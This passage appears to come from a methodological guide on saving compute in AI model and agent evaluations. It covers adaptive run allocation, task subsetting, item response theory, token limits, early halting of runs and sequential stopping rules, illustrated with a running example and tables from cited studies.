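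Finding the best division is NP-hard even when all the scores are known in advance, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Zouhar and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. They construct groups of models in which one model moves to its correct place only after a specific number of extra scores. Choosing which groups to correct within the budget is then equivalent to choosing which items to pack.

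They therefore propose two practical rules. Both begin by scoring every model on the same few items, five in the experiments.

Rank-weighted sampling then picks each model with probability proportional to 1/rank, using the current ranking. The reasoning is similar to that for noisy tasks in the previous section. If the aim is to minimise the weighted sum of the models' variances and all models are equally noisy, each model's number of scores should be proportional to the square root of its weight, which is 1/rank when the weight is 1/rank². If all weights are equal, each model should get the same number of scores.

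The confusion-minimizing rule also uses the gaps between models' average scores. For each pair of models, it estimates the probability that their current order is correct from the gap, the variances and the number of scores. It then picks the model for which one more score would raise these probabilities most, giving more weight to top models. Unlike rank-weighted sampling, it stops assigning runs to a leader that is already far ahead.

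The table shows how different methods would divide 180 runs among six models, rounded to whole runs. The OCBA row uses the distances from the earlier example.

| Method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rank-weighted sampling | 73 | 37 | 24 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Successive halving | 60 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OCBA | 71 | 67 | 17 | 17 | 4 | 4 |

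Zouhar and colleagues tested the rules on 37 past evaluations from WMT, a yearly machine translation competition. The evaluations averaged 15 models and 570 items, and people had already scored every model on every item, giving about 290,000 scores in total. They replayed each evaluation 100 times at a range of budgets. The next table shows the average agreement with the full ranking. Its last row gives a rough upper limit, from a step-by-step search that could look up all the scores.

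| Method | Agreement, top models weighted | Agreement, all pairs equal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Rank-weighted sampling | 0.951 | 0.885 |
| Confusion-minimizing rule | 0.950 | 0.881 |
| Successive halving | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Search with access to all scores | 0.951 | 0.894 |

On the measure that emphasises top models, rank-weighted sampling did as well as the search that could see the answers. The rise from 0.924 to 0.951 means that the weighted share of wrongly ordered pairs fell by about a third, from 3.8% to about 2.5%.

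### Ranking all the models

When every pair counted equally, both new rules did slightly worse than equal division, and successive halving did much worse. Successive halving leaves the models it drops early with few scores, so their order stays uncertain. A few other adaptive rules in the study did slightly better than equal division, but the highest result was only 0.898. An evaluator who needs a full ranking therefore gains little from using a more complicated rule than equal division.

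In the running case, this means one run of each of the six models on each of the 30 tasks. The 95% margin for the difference between two models is then about 0.10 for a fixed-set claim and 0.11 for a wider one. Models with neighbouring scores will often differ by less than that, and the evaluator can report them as tied. If a few of the ties matter, the evaluator could later run another batch with only those models, on all 30 tasks.

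### What changes when each score takes GPU-days

Most evidence for adaptive methods comes from settings where there are many candidates and each score takes few resources. In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024) compared 103 to 205 models, prompts or settings on sets of exam-style questions and chatbot instructions. Their methods found the best option with 5% to 15% of the usual resources. One of them, UCB-E, always tests the option with the highest plausible average, which is its average score so far plus a margin that shrinks as it gets more scores.

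In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) used UCB-E to choose a model for each role in an agent. UCB-E reduced testing by 62% to 76% on four benchmarks of about 200 items each, with 9 to 81 combinations of models to choose from. The strongest single model was sometimes the worst choice for a role.

Halving saves less with only six models, because there are fewer weak candidates to drop. Giving all six models 60 runs each would take 360 runs. Halving gives only the finalists 60 runs, which cuts the total to 180.

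The savings also depend on how close the best models' scores are. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues measure the difficulty of finding the best model by adding up 1 / distance² for every other model, where distance is how far its score falls below the leader's. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots, this figure was 966 with GPT-4 Turbo included and 4,462 without it, because the remaining top models were much closer together.

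Time is another constraint. If each run takes two days on one GPU, choosing each run only after scoring the previous one would take 360 days for 180 runs. With 60 GPUs, three rounds of halving would take six days, as would equal division. With 180 GPUs, equal division would take only two days, but halving would still take six because each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

*Review on Ranking and Selection* describes the same trade-off for simulations on parallel computers, where methods that work in stages typically need more samples but spend less time waiting. Halving may perform almost as well with large batches. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) compares a few large batches with one pull at a time for the same total budget and reports no loss in performance.

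Two or three rounds are therefore a reasonable choice for an evaluator looking for the best model. In the running case, the first round could test all six models on 15 randomly chosen tasks, using half the budget. The standard error of a lead would be about 0.08, so the evaluator could drop any model that trails the leader by more than 0.16, or two standard errors. If no model is that far behind, keeping all six for the other 15 tasks is safer than dropping three models on weak evidence. Rank-weighted sampling and OCBA can also work in rounds if the evaluator recalculates the shares only between rounds.

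Sometimes the top models are too close for further runs to be worthwhile. Harding and Kandasamy (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification*, weigh the cost of sampling against the penalty for choosing the wrong option. For two options, they show that sampling stops being worthwhile when the true lead falls below roughly:

√(run variance × cost of one run / cost of a wrong choice)

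If choosing the wrong model would cost as much as 180 runs, this lead is about 0.015 in the running example. Detecting a lead that small with 80% power would take about 2,800 runs of each model, so the evaluator would do better to choose either model, perhaps the cheaper one.

### Keeping the models' scores comparable

Models that get different numbers of runs often end up with scores on different tasks. Suppose the first ten tasks in the halving design are easier than the rest. A finalist averages 0.65 on those ten and 0.45 on the other 20, or 0.52 overall. A model dropped after the first round averaged 0.55 on the easy ten. If the evaluator sorts the models by average score, the dropped model ranks above the finalist, even though it scored 0.10 lower on the tasks both attempted.

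Zouhar and colleagues measured the effect by putting the easiest items first. With simple averages, weighted agreement fell from 0.951 to 0.849 for rank-weighted sampling and from 0.949 to 0.749 for a method that drops one model at a time. Both adaptive methods therefore did worse with this order than equal division, which reached 0.873.

They correct for this by treating each score as the sum of the model's quality, the item's difficulty and random noise. They estimate the qualities and difficulties from the available scores, then use them to fill in the missing scores. In the example above, the dropped model's estimated overall score would be about 0.42, which is 0.10 below the finalist's. Filling in the scores raised the agreement from 0.849 to 0.903 for rank-weighted sampling and from 0.749 to 0.912 for dropping one model at a time. The method assumes that each item is equally hard for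 every model, so the filled-in scores are less reliable when task-by-model variance is large. It is better to avoid the problem by choosing the first tasks at random and giving them to every model. Zouhar and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, a comparison of two models is most precise when the model with more runs is given all the tasks that the other model is given.

Another common way to save runs is to reuse a baseline's old scores. This is risky if anything besides the model has changed since, such as the scaffold, the grader, the hardware or the time limit. Suppose a scaffold update raises every model's score by 0.05. Comparing new models with the baseline's old scores will then overstate their advantage by 0.05, however many times the evaluator runs them.

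Clinical trials have the same problem when new treatments join partway through. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2024) explains that including control patients from before a treatment joined can make its estimated effect more precise, but also biased if conditions have changed. A regression with a separate term for each period can remove the bias if the change affects all groups by the same amount. In a model evaluation that uses this regression, old baseline runs help compare new models with the baseline only if another system also has runs under both the old and the new conditions. Otherwise, they can be used to measure how much the baseline's own score changed but add nothing to the comparison.

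A small check can miss a change that matters. Suppose the baseline has three old runs on each of ten tasks, and the evaluator repeats each task once under the new conditions. The standard error of the estimated change is about 0.07, so a shift of 0.10 could easily go unnoticed. Rerunning the baseline alongside the new models is safer.

The √k rule may also not apply when models arrive at different times. Bofill Roig and colleagues studied two treatments with a shared control group. If the second treatment joins after half of the patients have taken part, the best plan is to divide the remaining patients equally between that treatment and new controls. Similarly, an evaluator who adds one late model and can't reuse the old baseline runs should divide the remaining runs equally between that model and the baseline.

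## Running fewer tasks or shorter runs

An evaluator can also save compute by leaving out some tasks or by cutting runs short. If the plan includes repeats, it is usually better to cut those first, because dropping tasks adds more error to a claim about the whole benchmark. Task subsets are therefore most useful when even one run of every task would exceed the budget, or when a developer tests many versions of a system on the same benchmark.

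### Sampling within groups of tasks

The simplest way to choose a subset of tasks is at random. The average score on a random subset is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the tasks, but a small subset may happen to contain mostly easy ones. To prevent this, the evaluator can use stratified sampling, which means sorting the tasks into groups, for example by difficulty, and drawing the same share at random from each group.

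Suppose one model's true averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the 30 tasks, and the evaluator wants to estimate its overall score from 15 of them with three runs each. A simple random subset gives a standard error of 0.061. If the evaluator can use earlier results to sort the tasks into three equal groups by difficulty, drawing five from each group reduces the standard error to 0.035.

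Sorting by difficulty helps much less when comparing two models, because most of the effect of difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Grouping by subject may then be more useful. If model A is better at language tasks and model B at image tasks, a subset with too many language tasks would favour A.

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, tested difficulty groups on a deployed data-analysis agent with a benchmark of 519 questions. They used 287 earlier runs to sort the questions by difficulty, divided them into one group for each question they wanted in the subset, and took the middle question from each group. On 287 later runs, these subsets gave scores closer to the full score than random subsets did at every size they tried. The same subsets also worked on five other families of agents, although not at every size for every family. Sorting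 the questions using 14 runs from a single day gave about the same accuracy as using four weeks of runs.

An evaluator could divide 30 research tasks into three to five groups. There is little to group with only seven tasks, and leaving out two removes more than a quarter of the benchmark.

### Keeping tasks of middling difficulty

Tasks that every system passes or every system fails don't help rank the systems. If a system passes a task with probability p, one standard measure of how much the result reveals about its ability is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10% or 90%.

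*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes a simple rule of keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. The data came from seven benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

One test of the rule chose tasks using agents from some scaffolds, then used those tasks to rank agents with a different scaffold. Another chose tasks using agents submitted before a certain date, then ranked later agents. The table shows how closely these rankings matched the full benchmark's, where 1 means the same order.

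| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Reduction | Rank correlation, new scaffolds | Rank correlation, later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 56% | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 50% | 0.926 | 0.974 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 58% | 0.896 | 0.968 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | 70% | – | 0.950 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 28 | 44% | 0.956 | 0.945 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 67% | 0.912 | 0.903 |
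| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 68% | 0.909 | 0.930 |

Other subsets of the same size did worse. Across all tests, the average rank correlation was 0.91 for tasks of medium difficulty, 0.88 for an even spread over difficulty levels, 0.82 for random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest tasks. Random subsets also gave inconsistent results, with correlations ranging from 0.59 to 0.91 on CORE-Bench Hard.

These correlations probably make the rule look somewhat better than it is. The full score includes the same runs of the selected tasks, so a lucky run raises both the subset score and the full score. Ranking dozens of very different agents roughly correctly is also easier than telling the best two apart. Absolute scores were much harder to predict than rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the share of variation in full scores that the subset predicted fell from 0.90 to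 0.65 when the scaffold was new.

The saving is much smaller than is possible for question sets. Hugging Face puts it at a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. It also notes that no general method exists for benchmarks where agents train models.

The rule also needs results from earlier agents on every task. Ndzomga recommends at least five to ten agents, and about 15 for stable choices. In the running example, testing ten agents once on all 30 tasks would take 600 GPU-days, far more than the whole budget, so the rule is practical only if someone has already published results for each task. The rule can also fail when few tasks have middling difficulty. Only four of SciCode's 65 tasks were in the range, and the rank correlation there was 0.74.

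Research tasks raise two further problems. First, many are scored between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail, and a middling average on such a task does not show that it can distinguish better systems from worse ones, because every system may score about 0.5. A task distinguishes systems well when their averages differ by a large amount relative to the run variance. Second, the rule drops the hardest tasks, which are often the most important for safety. A first success on one of them may be the earliest sign of a new capability.

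If difficulty is spread evenly, the rule would keep about 12 tasks in a benchmark of 30 and only three in a benchmark of seven. For benchmarks this small, it is safer to leave out only tasks on which all current systems score near zero or near the maximum, and to run those tasks again whenever a much stronger model appears.

### Choosing each task from the results so far

Adaptive testing chooses each task based on how the system did on the previous ones. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that describes the chance of passing a task in terms of the system's ability and the task's properties. The version that Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, call the two-parameter form is:

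chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance rises as ability increases.

The next task is the one with the most Fisher information about the system's ability, which for this formula is:

information = a² × chance of passing × chance of failing

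*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) explains that information adds up across tasks, and that the most informative task is the one expected to reduce the variance of the ability estimate the most.

Suppose four tasks are available. As in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), the evaluator starts by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

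| Task | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | Already run |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

1. At the starting estimate of 0, task 2 has the most information, so the system attempts it first. It passes, which raises the estimate to 0.52. The uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, falls from 1 to about 0.75.
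2. At the new estimate, task 3 has the most information. Task 4 is closer to the system's estimated ability, but its lower discrimination makes it less useful. The system fails task 3, which lowers the estimate to 0.31 and the uncertainty to about 0.63. If it had passed, the estimate would have risen to 1.10.

The process continues for a fixed number of tasks or until the estimate is precise enough. The evaluator can then predict the full score by using the formula to estimate the chance of passing each remaining task. The formula is for pass-or-fail tasks, but *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores, which many research tasks use.

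She and Lin compared two versions of adaptive testing against random subsets and difficulty groups. The simpler version gives each run a single ability and every task the same discrimination, while the other allows several abilities. The table shows the average error in the estimated score, in percentage points.

| Questions run | Random | Difficulty groups | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
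|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

With 10 or 30 questions, the simpler version did worse than random selection. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) may explain why. It reports that choosing tasks purely by information tends to pick ones that are too hard and too similar, so it instead chooses the most informative tasks within each difficulty group. The version with several abilities was the most accurate at every size, but She and Lin still deployed the difficulty groups because they were simpler to run and allowed all the questions to run in parallel. Running in parallel matters even more when each run takes two days.

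### Why adaptive testing needs many earlier models

The evaluator has to estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination from earlier results, a step called calibration. She and Lin used 287 runs for this, and Land and Bikel used 114 models. With only a few systems, the estimates are poor. If five of ten earlier systems passed a task, the 95% interval for its pass rate runs from about 24% to 76%, and discrimination is even harder to estimate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) also warns about calibrating with few models. If no earlier system passed a task, the evaluator can tell that it is hard but not how hard.

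Information about a new system can partly make up for a short test. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) starts a coding agent's ability estimate from earlier results for its model and scaffold instead of from a general average. This improves the choice of the first task, but the tasks still need calibration.

Calibration also goes out of date as models improve. Suppose a new model has an ability of 3 on the scale in the example. Its chance of passing task 2 is 99.8%, so the task's information falls from 1.00 to 0.01. The model would pass almost every calibrated task, and the evaluator would learn only that it is better than the earlier models. The most informative tasks would now be those that no earlier model passed, but their difficulty estimates are the least reliable. The order of difficulty may also be different for a new model.

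The remedy is to run the full benchmark on some new systems and recalibrate. She and Lin recommend doing this after major changes to an agent's model, prompts or tools, and periodically checking the subset against a full run. Ndzomga suggests choosing new tasks if the rank correlation with a full run falls below 0.75.

Adaptive testing is a poor fit for a set of 7 to 30 research tasks. There are few tasks to choose from, few earlier systems have attempted them under the same conditions, and waiting for each result before picking the next task would make the evaluation much slower.

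### How many tasks are needed for the same decision

A subset of tasks that estimates scores well may still lead to the wrong conclusion about which of two systems is better. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, studied this by replaying completed benchmarks. For each pair of systems, Huang revealed the recorded results in many different orders and checked whether a partial set of tasks led to the same decision as the full set.

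The partial evaluation tested whether system A beat system B by more than a chosen threshold of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. It randomly resampled the observed tasks at least 200 times and left the comparison unresolved if more than 5% of the resamples supported the opposite answer. It also had to include tasks from every code repository, difficulty level within each part of the benchmark, or subject area, roughly in proportion to the size of each group.

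Huang counted a share of tasks as sufficient if it met all of these targets:

- At most 5% of the comparisons that A wins on the full benchmark, and at most 5% of those it does not, get the wrong answer.
- At most 5% of comparisons get an answer before the tasks cover the required groups.
- At most 25% of comparisons remain unresolved.

The data covered two versions of SWE-bench, τ-bench, and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The table shows the smallest sufficient share, in steps of five percentage points up to 95%.

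| Benchmark | Systems | Tasks | Any lead | Lead above 5 points | Lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 4 | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | About 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | 300 | Not by 95% | 55% | 35% |

The main problem on SWE-bench was unresolved comparisons. Running a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks kept wrong answers within the target but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still unresolved after running 95% of the tasks.

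The high figure for SWE-bench Verified is probably due more to the coverage rule than to close scores. About 70% of its pairs of systems differ by more than 10 points on the full benchmark, nearly the same share as on AppWorld. Unresolved comparisons fall when the share of tasks rises from 75% to 90%, which Huang links to better coverage of the repositories. The coverage rule also mattered on SWE-bench Lite, where requiring one task fewer from each group, but still at least one, made 75% of the tasks enough to detect any lead.

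The decision rule is also stricter than it needs to be for a claim about a fixed set of tasks, because its resampling ignores how few tasks are left. Suppose two systems get different results on 20% of SWE-bench Lite's 300 tasks. After 285 tasks, the rule would still require a lead of about 12 tasks to decide between them, although their results would probably differ on only about three of the last 15. A rule that accounted for the number of tasks left would resolve more comparisons, so some of Huang's percentages are better read as properties of this rule than as the minimum amount of evidence needed.

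Running the cheapest tasks first did badly. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the total cost, but it never covered all the subject areas. When the evaluator had to give an answer, the answer was wrong for four of the five comparisons with a true lead above 5 points, including both of those above 10 points. This evidence is limited because it comes from only four systems, but it is a good reason not to start with the shortest research tasks and stop when the money runs out.

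The percentages can't be applied directly to small benchmarks. On AppWorld, 15% is about 88 tasks, more than any research benchmark described earlier has. In the running case of 30 tasks, 15% would be four or five. With five random tasks and three runs of each, the 95% margin for one model's lead over another on all 30 tasks would be about 0.18, compared with 0.058 for the full set. An evaluator with 7 to 30 research tasks should therefore normally run all of them.

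### Lower limits on time and tokens

Shorter runs let the evaluator keep every task, but the score then measures what a system can do within the lower limit. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports each model's time horizon in tests of cyber skills, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

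The increase is so large because longer tasks need more compute. In AISI's cyber tasks and in software tasks from METR, the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and leaves short tasks mostly unaffected. It also underestimates newer models more, since they made better use of the extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, so a low limit could make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is.

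Some benchmarks may have higher token limits than necessary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Raising it from about 16 million to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, increased them by only 0.3 points. Evaluators may therefore be able to lower the usual limit on SWE-Bench Pro, although this experiment doesn't show by how much.

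Full-length runs can help answer that question. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so they could plot scores against tokens without separate runs at every limit. An evaluator could do the same with GPU-hours by scoring models saved at several points in a few pilot runs. This gives only a rough guide, because an agent that knows it has less time may plan differently. With a five-hour limit, the agent in the PostTrainBench run described earlier would have ended with nothing unless it had chosen a smaller training job from the start.

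A shorter limit improves a comparison only if most of the difference between the models remains. Suppose halving the limit in the running example allows 360 runs of 1 GPU-day each, so that two models can attempt each of the 30 tasks six times instead of three, and the variances stay the same. The standard error for a fixed-set claim would fall from 0.030 to 0.021. But if the shorter limit also reduced the true lead by more than 29%, the lead would be harder to detect. For a claim about a wider set of tasks, the threshold is about 15%.

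Several short runs may be more useful than one long run when the question is whether a system can succeed at all. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. With ten short attempts, the chance of at least one success rose from 66% to 72% on Terminal-Bench and from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. But the benefit was smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did better with one long attempt.

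Cutting a limit can also save less than the size of the cut suggests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs in which the agents left more than half of their model-fee budget unspent, and one stopped seven hours before its deadline. Many runs have more than one limit. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each run had 10 hours on one GPU and an allowance of 5 million weighted tokens. If most runs use up their tokens first, cutting the hours saves little.

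When an evaluation has 7 to 30 research tasks, moderately lowering the limit on run length is often a better way to save compute than dropping tasks, provided that every system gets the same limit and the claim states it. Lowering the limit is a poor choice for testing whether a model stays below a safety threshold, because the model may fail only because the run was too short.

### Skipping execution

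Evaluators can also leave out the part of the task that uses the most compute. In PaperBench Code-Dev, agents write the code to replicate a paper, but the grader judges the code without executing it. Hugging Face reports that this halves the cost of the runs to about $4,000 for all 20 papers and lowers the grading cost from $66 to $10 per paper.

If the evaluation doesn't execute the agent's code, the score measures whether the code looks right. It leaves out a large part of machine learning research, such as noticing that a training job will take too long, finding a faulty configuration file or deciding what to do after a disappointing result. If model A writes better first drafts and model B is better at fixing them, the versions with and without execution could rank the models in opposite orders. Only the full version can support a claim about doing research, but an evaluator could use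 the version without execution to screen many systems, then run the full version on the best few.

Precomputed results can also replace training. Hugging Face gives the example of NAS-Bench-101, a table of results for different neural network designs that took more than 100 TPU-years to build (a TPU is an AI chip). Someone testing a method for finding good designs can look up each result instead of training the network. This works only when the designs come from a fixed list, so it doesn't suit tasks in which agents can write any code.

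### Halting a run when its outcome seems clear

The outcome of some runs is effectively settled long before they end. An agent may already have made the correct change and be running extra tests, or it may be repeating the same failed attempt. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise such runs and stop them.

They collected more than 21,000 completed runs with known outcomes from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon, a set of tasks that require many different tools. For each benchmark, they trained one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure from the run so far. The classifiers used features such as the number of edits and tests, repeated actions, error messages and the text of recent steps. On SWE-bench Verified, they could also compare the agent's work with the correct solution.

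After each step of a new run, both classifiers estimate their probabilities. If either passes its threshold, the run stops and that classifier's prediction becomes the run's result. To test this on unfamiliar agents, Shi and colleagues left each agent out of the training data in turn. For Terminal-Bench, they also removed all other agents with the same model or with the same scaffold.

| Benchmark | Left out of training | Threshold | Reduction in steps | Average change in an agent's score |
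|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The agent | 0.95 | 26% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Its model | 0.90 | 25% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Its scaffold | 0.85 | 18% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | The agent | 0.90 | 23% | 0.9 points |

Predictions for the halted runs were correct 89% to 97% of the time, and the rank correlation with the full results was at least 0.959. Predictions of failure were generally more reliable than predictions of success, so Shi and colleagues used only predictions of failure for the rankings on Terminal-Bench and Toolathlon. With an unfamiliar scaffold, using only these predictions reduced the saving to 13%. Lower thresholds save more but distort scores more. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.75 removed 63% of the steps and changed scores by an average of 4.1 points.

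The errors don't affect all agents equally. When Shi and colleagues left out the agent's model and stopped only predicted failures, scores on Terminal-Bench fell by an average of 2.0 points, but those of the three best agents fell by 3.6, 1.2 and 4.6. A strong agent may recover from a situation in which earlier agents usually failed, and stopping the run removes that success. This is a particular problem when evaluating new models. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for frequent tests during development, and complete runs for published scores.

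It is less suitable for research tasks. A benchmark on which ten earlier agents each attempted 30 tasks three times would provide 900 runs for training, compared with about 7,000 or more for each benchmark in the study. Research scores can also keep improving until the end, as they did in the PostTrainBench run. The measured savings are in steps and tokens, but if one step starts a ten-hour training job, stopping after that job saves almost no GPU time.

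An evaluator can release the GPUs as soon as an agent submits its final answer, which saves compute without predicting anything. If the evaluator also stops runs early based on their predicted results, letting a random share of those runs continue would show how often the predictions are wrong. With 90 runs per model and a third of them due to be stopped, continuing one in five of that third would check only six predictions, too few to correct the score with any confidence.

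## Stopping at planned checks or at a set precision

An evaluator can also keep every run at full length and end the evaluation early. If model A is far ahead of model B after 60 runs, the remaining 120 may add little. However, stopping because of the results so far makes false findings more likely unless the evaluator adjusts for it. The usual solution is to schedule a few checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one.

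### Why repeated checks mislead

An ordinary test at the 5% level counts a lead as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If two models are equally good, a single test produces such a lead by chance 5% of the time. An evaluator who tests after every batch and stops at the first significant result gives chance several opportunities. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, lists the resulting error rates for equally spaced tests:

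| Number of tests | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five tests give a 14% chance of at least one false finding. This is lower than the 23% for tests on separate data because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones. In the running case, three checks would raise the error rate to 11%, and a check after every pair of runs would raise it to about 36%.

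The problem comes from decisions that depend on which model is ahead. An evaluator can safely look at costs, crashes and grader faults between batches, as long as they would respond the same way whichever model was leading.

### Thresholds for a few planned checks

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Thresholds are usually given as p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large in either direction if the models are equally good. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every check. The O'Brien–Fleming method, from 1979, is extremely strict at first and becomes more lenient as data accumulate. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives these thresholds for five checks and an overall error rate of 5%, although the Haybittle–Peto method meets that rate only approximately:

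| Method | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

A constant threshold makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a finding at the end. Pocock describes a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five checks. At the last check, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.039. This would have counted as a finding in a single test. It missed Pocock's constant threshold of 0.0158 but would have met the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 0.0417. Because the choice of method can decide whether a result counts as a finding, an evaluator has to make it before seeing any results.

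In the running case, each batch of 60 runs can be one run of every task by both models. For a fixed-set claim, the standard error of the lead is 0.052 after one batch, 0.037 after two and 0.030 after three. With three checks, Pocock's threshold is 2.29 standard errors each time, and the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds are 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00. The evaluator can convert these into the lead needed to stop:

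| Method | After 60 runs | After 120 runs | After 180 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | – | – | 0.058 |
| Pocock | 0.118 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

The savings depend on how far apart the models really are. The next table shows the average number of runs each method would use.

| True lead | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 176 | 179 |
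| 0.05 | 162 | 171 |
| 0.1 | 116 | 139 |
| 0.2 | 63 | 81 |

With a true lead of 0.1, a single test after 180 runs would detect the lead 92% of the time, compared with about 91% for O'Brien–Fleming and 88% for Pocock. O'Brien–Fleming is therefore safer when the comparison itself matters most, and Pocock is better when the evaluator has a good use for the GPU-days saved. Neither saves many GPU-days when the models are close.

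Adding checks beyond the first few lowers the average sample size only slightly. Pocock calculated how many patients a trial would need for a 90% chance of detecting a given difference. Compared with a single test at the end, the average number was 22% lower with two checks, 28% lower with three, 31% lower with five and 33% lower with twenty. The maximum number also rose, by 15% with three checks and 33% with twenty.

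At the first check, after one batch, no task has any repeats, so a fixed-set claim needs a run variance from a pilot or an earlier model. If neither is available, the evaluator can use the spread of leads across tasks, which raises the expected standard error from 0.052 to 0.058 and makes early stopping slightly harder.

### When the checks move

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original thresholds assume a fixed number of equally spaced checks. On a shared cluster, an outage or a queue can easily delay part of a batch. Error spending deals with this by fixing how much of the 5% error rate the evaluator may have used by each stage, instead of fixing the thresholds themselves. *Sequential monitoring of response-adaptive randomized clinical trials* (2010) gives three common spending functions, where t is the share of the planned information collected so far and Φ is the cumulative normal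 distribution:

- O'Brien–Fleming-like: 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96 / √t))
- Linear: 0.05 × t
- Pocock-like: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t)

| Spending function | Used by t = 1/3 | Used by t = 2/3 | Used by t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming-like | 0.0007 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| Linear | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| Pocock-like | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.05 |

At the first check, the p-value threshold equals the error used so far. At later checks, software finds the threshold that uses exactly the additional error allotted to that check, allowing for the overlap with earlier data. If an outage moved the first check from a third of the information to a half, the first O'Brien–Fleming-like threshold would rise from 0.0007 to 0.0056. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) notes that the number of checks can change too. But the evaluator must not move or add a check because the results look promising.

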